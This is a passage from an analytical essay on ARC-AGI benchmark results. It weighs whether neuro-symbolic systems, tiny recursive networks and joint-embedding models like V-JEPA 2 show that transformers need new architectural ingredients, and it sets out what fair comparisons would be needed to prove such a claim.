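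Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with that winner, a neural system called NVARC, and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods together beat either alone. The gain looks like about 7.5 points, but the scores come from different sets of puzzles. It also need not depend on the symbols. Entrants may submit two answers per puzzle, so any partner that solves some puzzles NVARC misses will raise the total. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, at least one of them would solve

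1 − (1 − 0.24) × (1 − 0.133) ≈ 34%

which is slightly more than the combination achieved. Pairing NVARC with a second neural system of AlexNot's strength would show whether the symbols contribute anything special.

AlexNot's one clear advantage as a partner is that it gets through all 240 competition puzzles in under five minutes. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* reports that the Qwen3.8-27B model scored 44.03 alone, but 40.28 when a slower partner, a version of NVARC, used the first four and a half hours.

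Purely symbolic systems still fall far short of the winners. The one in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) solved 110 of 400 public evaluation puzzles from the easier ARC-AGI-1, with up to 64 minutes for each, and had more trouble with ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to pure symbolic AI. They offer AlexNot as evidence that symbolic reasoning can make systems cheaper and easier to inspect, not that networks need it.

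### Small recursive networks

If large models fail because they lack the right architecture, a small network that has it might beat them. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has about 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical large language model. It keeps a draft answer and a separate working state, and applies the same network repeatedly to improve both. Training corrects successive drafts as well as the last. ARC Prize reports scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and gave the work first place in its 2025 paper awards. Another winner, CompressARC, trains a separate network on each puzzle, with no other data, and solves 20% to 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

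These results show that high scores on ARC-AGI-1 don't require a huge network or web text, but they are weaker evidence that recursion helps. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM. Like many such systems, it trains on the example pairs of the test puzzles, but not on the answers it must predict. Vakde adapted the model to the task by giving each puzzle its own learned vector and encoding each cell's position in the grid.

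Vakde matched TRM's scores with a transformer that doesn't use TRM's recursion. The two systems differed in size, data preparation and compute, so the comparison can't show which design learns more from the same resources. Small networks have since done better. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

### Joint-embedding models

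LeCun's proposal is harder to compare with language models because it changes both what a network learns to predict and how its parts fit together. The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, while LeCun still worked there. The model has about 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of video to predict vectors representing hidden parts of the video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, a version of it could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. The arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

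V-JEPA 2 successfully uses a learned world model to choose actions, but its networks are transformers, so it is not evidence that transformers need to be replaced. Meta compared it with robot systems that differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the result comes from predicting vectors. A fair test would train two video models of the same size on the same recordings with the same compute, one to predict vectors and the other to predict pixels or tokens, then test both on the same robot tasks.

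### What would show that an architectural ingredient is necessary

Researchers can't easily show that an added ingredient is necessary, because one ordinary transformer that succeeds without it would refute the claim. A transformer's failure is weak evidence unless it is compared fairly with the system that has the ingredient. Researchers would have to train both on the same data with equal compute, at several sizes, and give them the same memory, tools and time to reason. The claim would have strong support if the transformer's errors stopped falling as it grew, and the other system solved the task but failed when the ingredient was removed.

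The last step matters because a new design usually brings other changes with it. Architecture can determine whether a network learns something. For example, transformers learned from family transcripts to link words to scenes, but the older LSTM design did not. In that case, though, the transformer had the necessary ingredient.

There is a proven limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass, but writing out intermediate steps gets around it. Tests therefore have to include reasoning and tools. A claim that the bare network needs a new component may be true of the network but not of the system people use.

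The main obstacle to knowing whether the ARC-AGI-3 games require a new architecture is that OpenAI has kept Astra's design secret. If Astra is an ordinary transformer, it has already shown that they don't. If OpenAI built a symbolic module into it, Marcus would have a much stronger case. Researchers could answer the question without OpenAI's help by testing an open model, whose network anyone can inspect. They could take the model in Frieder's system, let it keep its full reasoning and its notes, and remove its ability to run code. If it still solved new games, neither a symbolic module nor an interpreter would be necessary. If it failed, they could train larger versions in the same way to see whether the failure went away.
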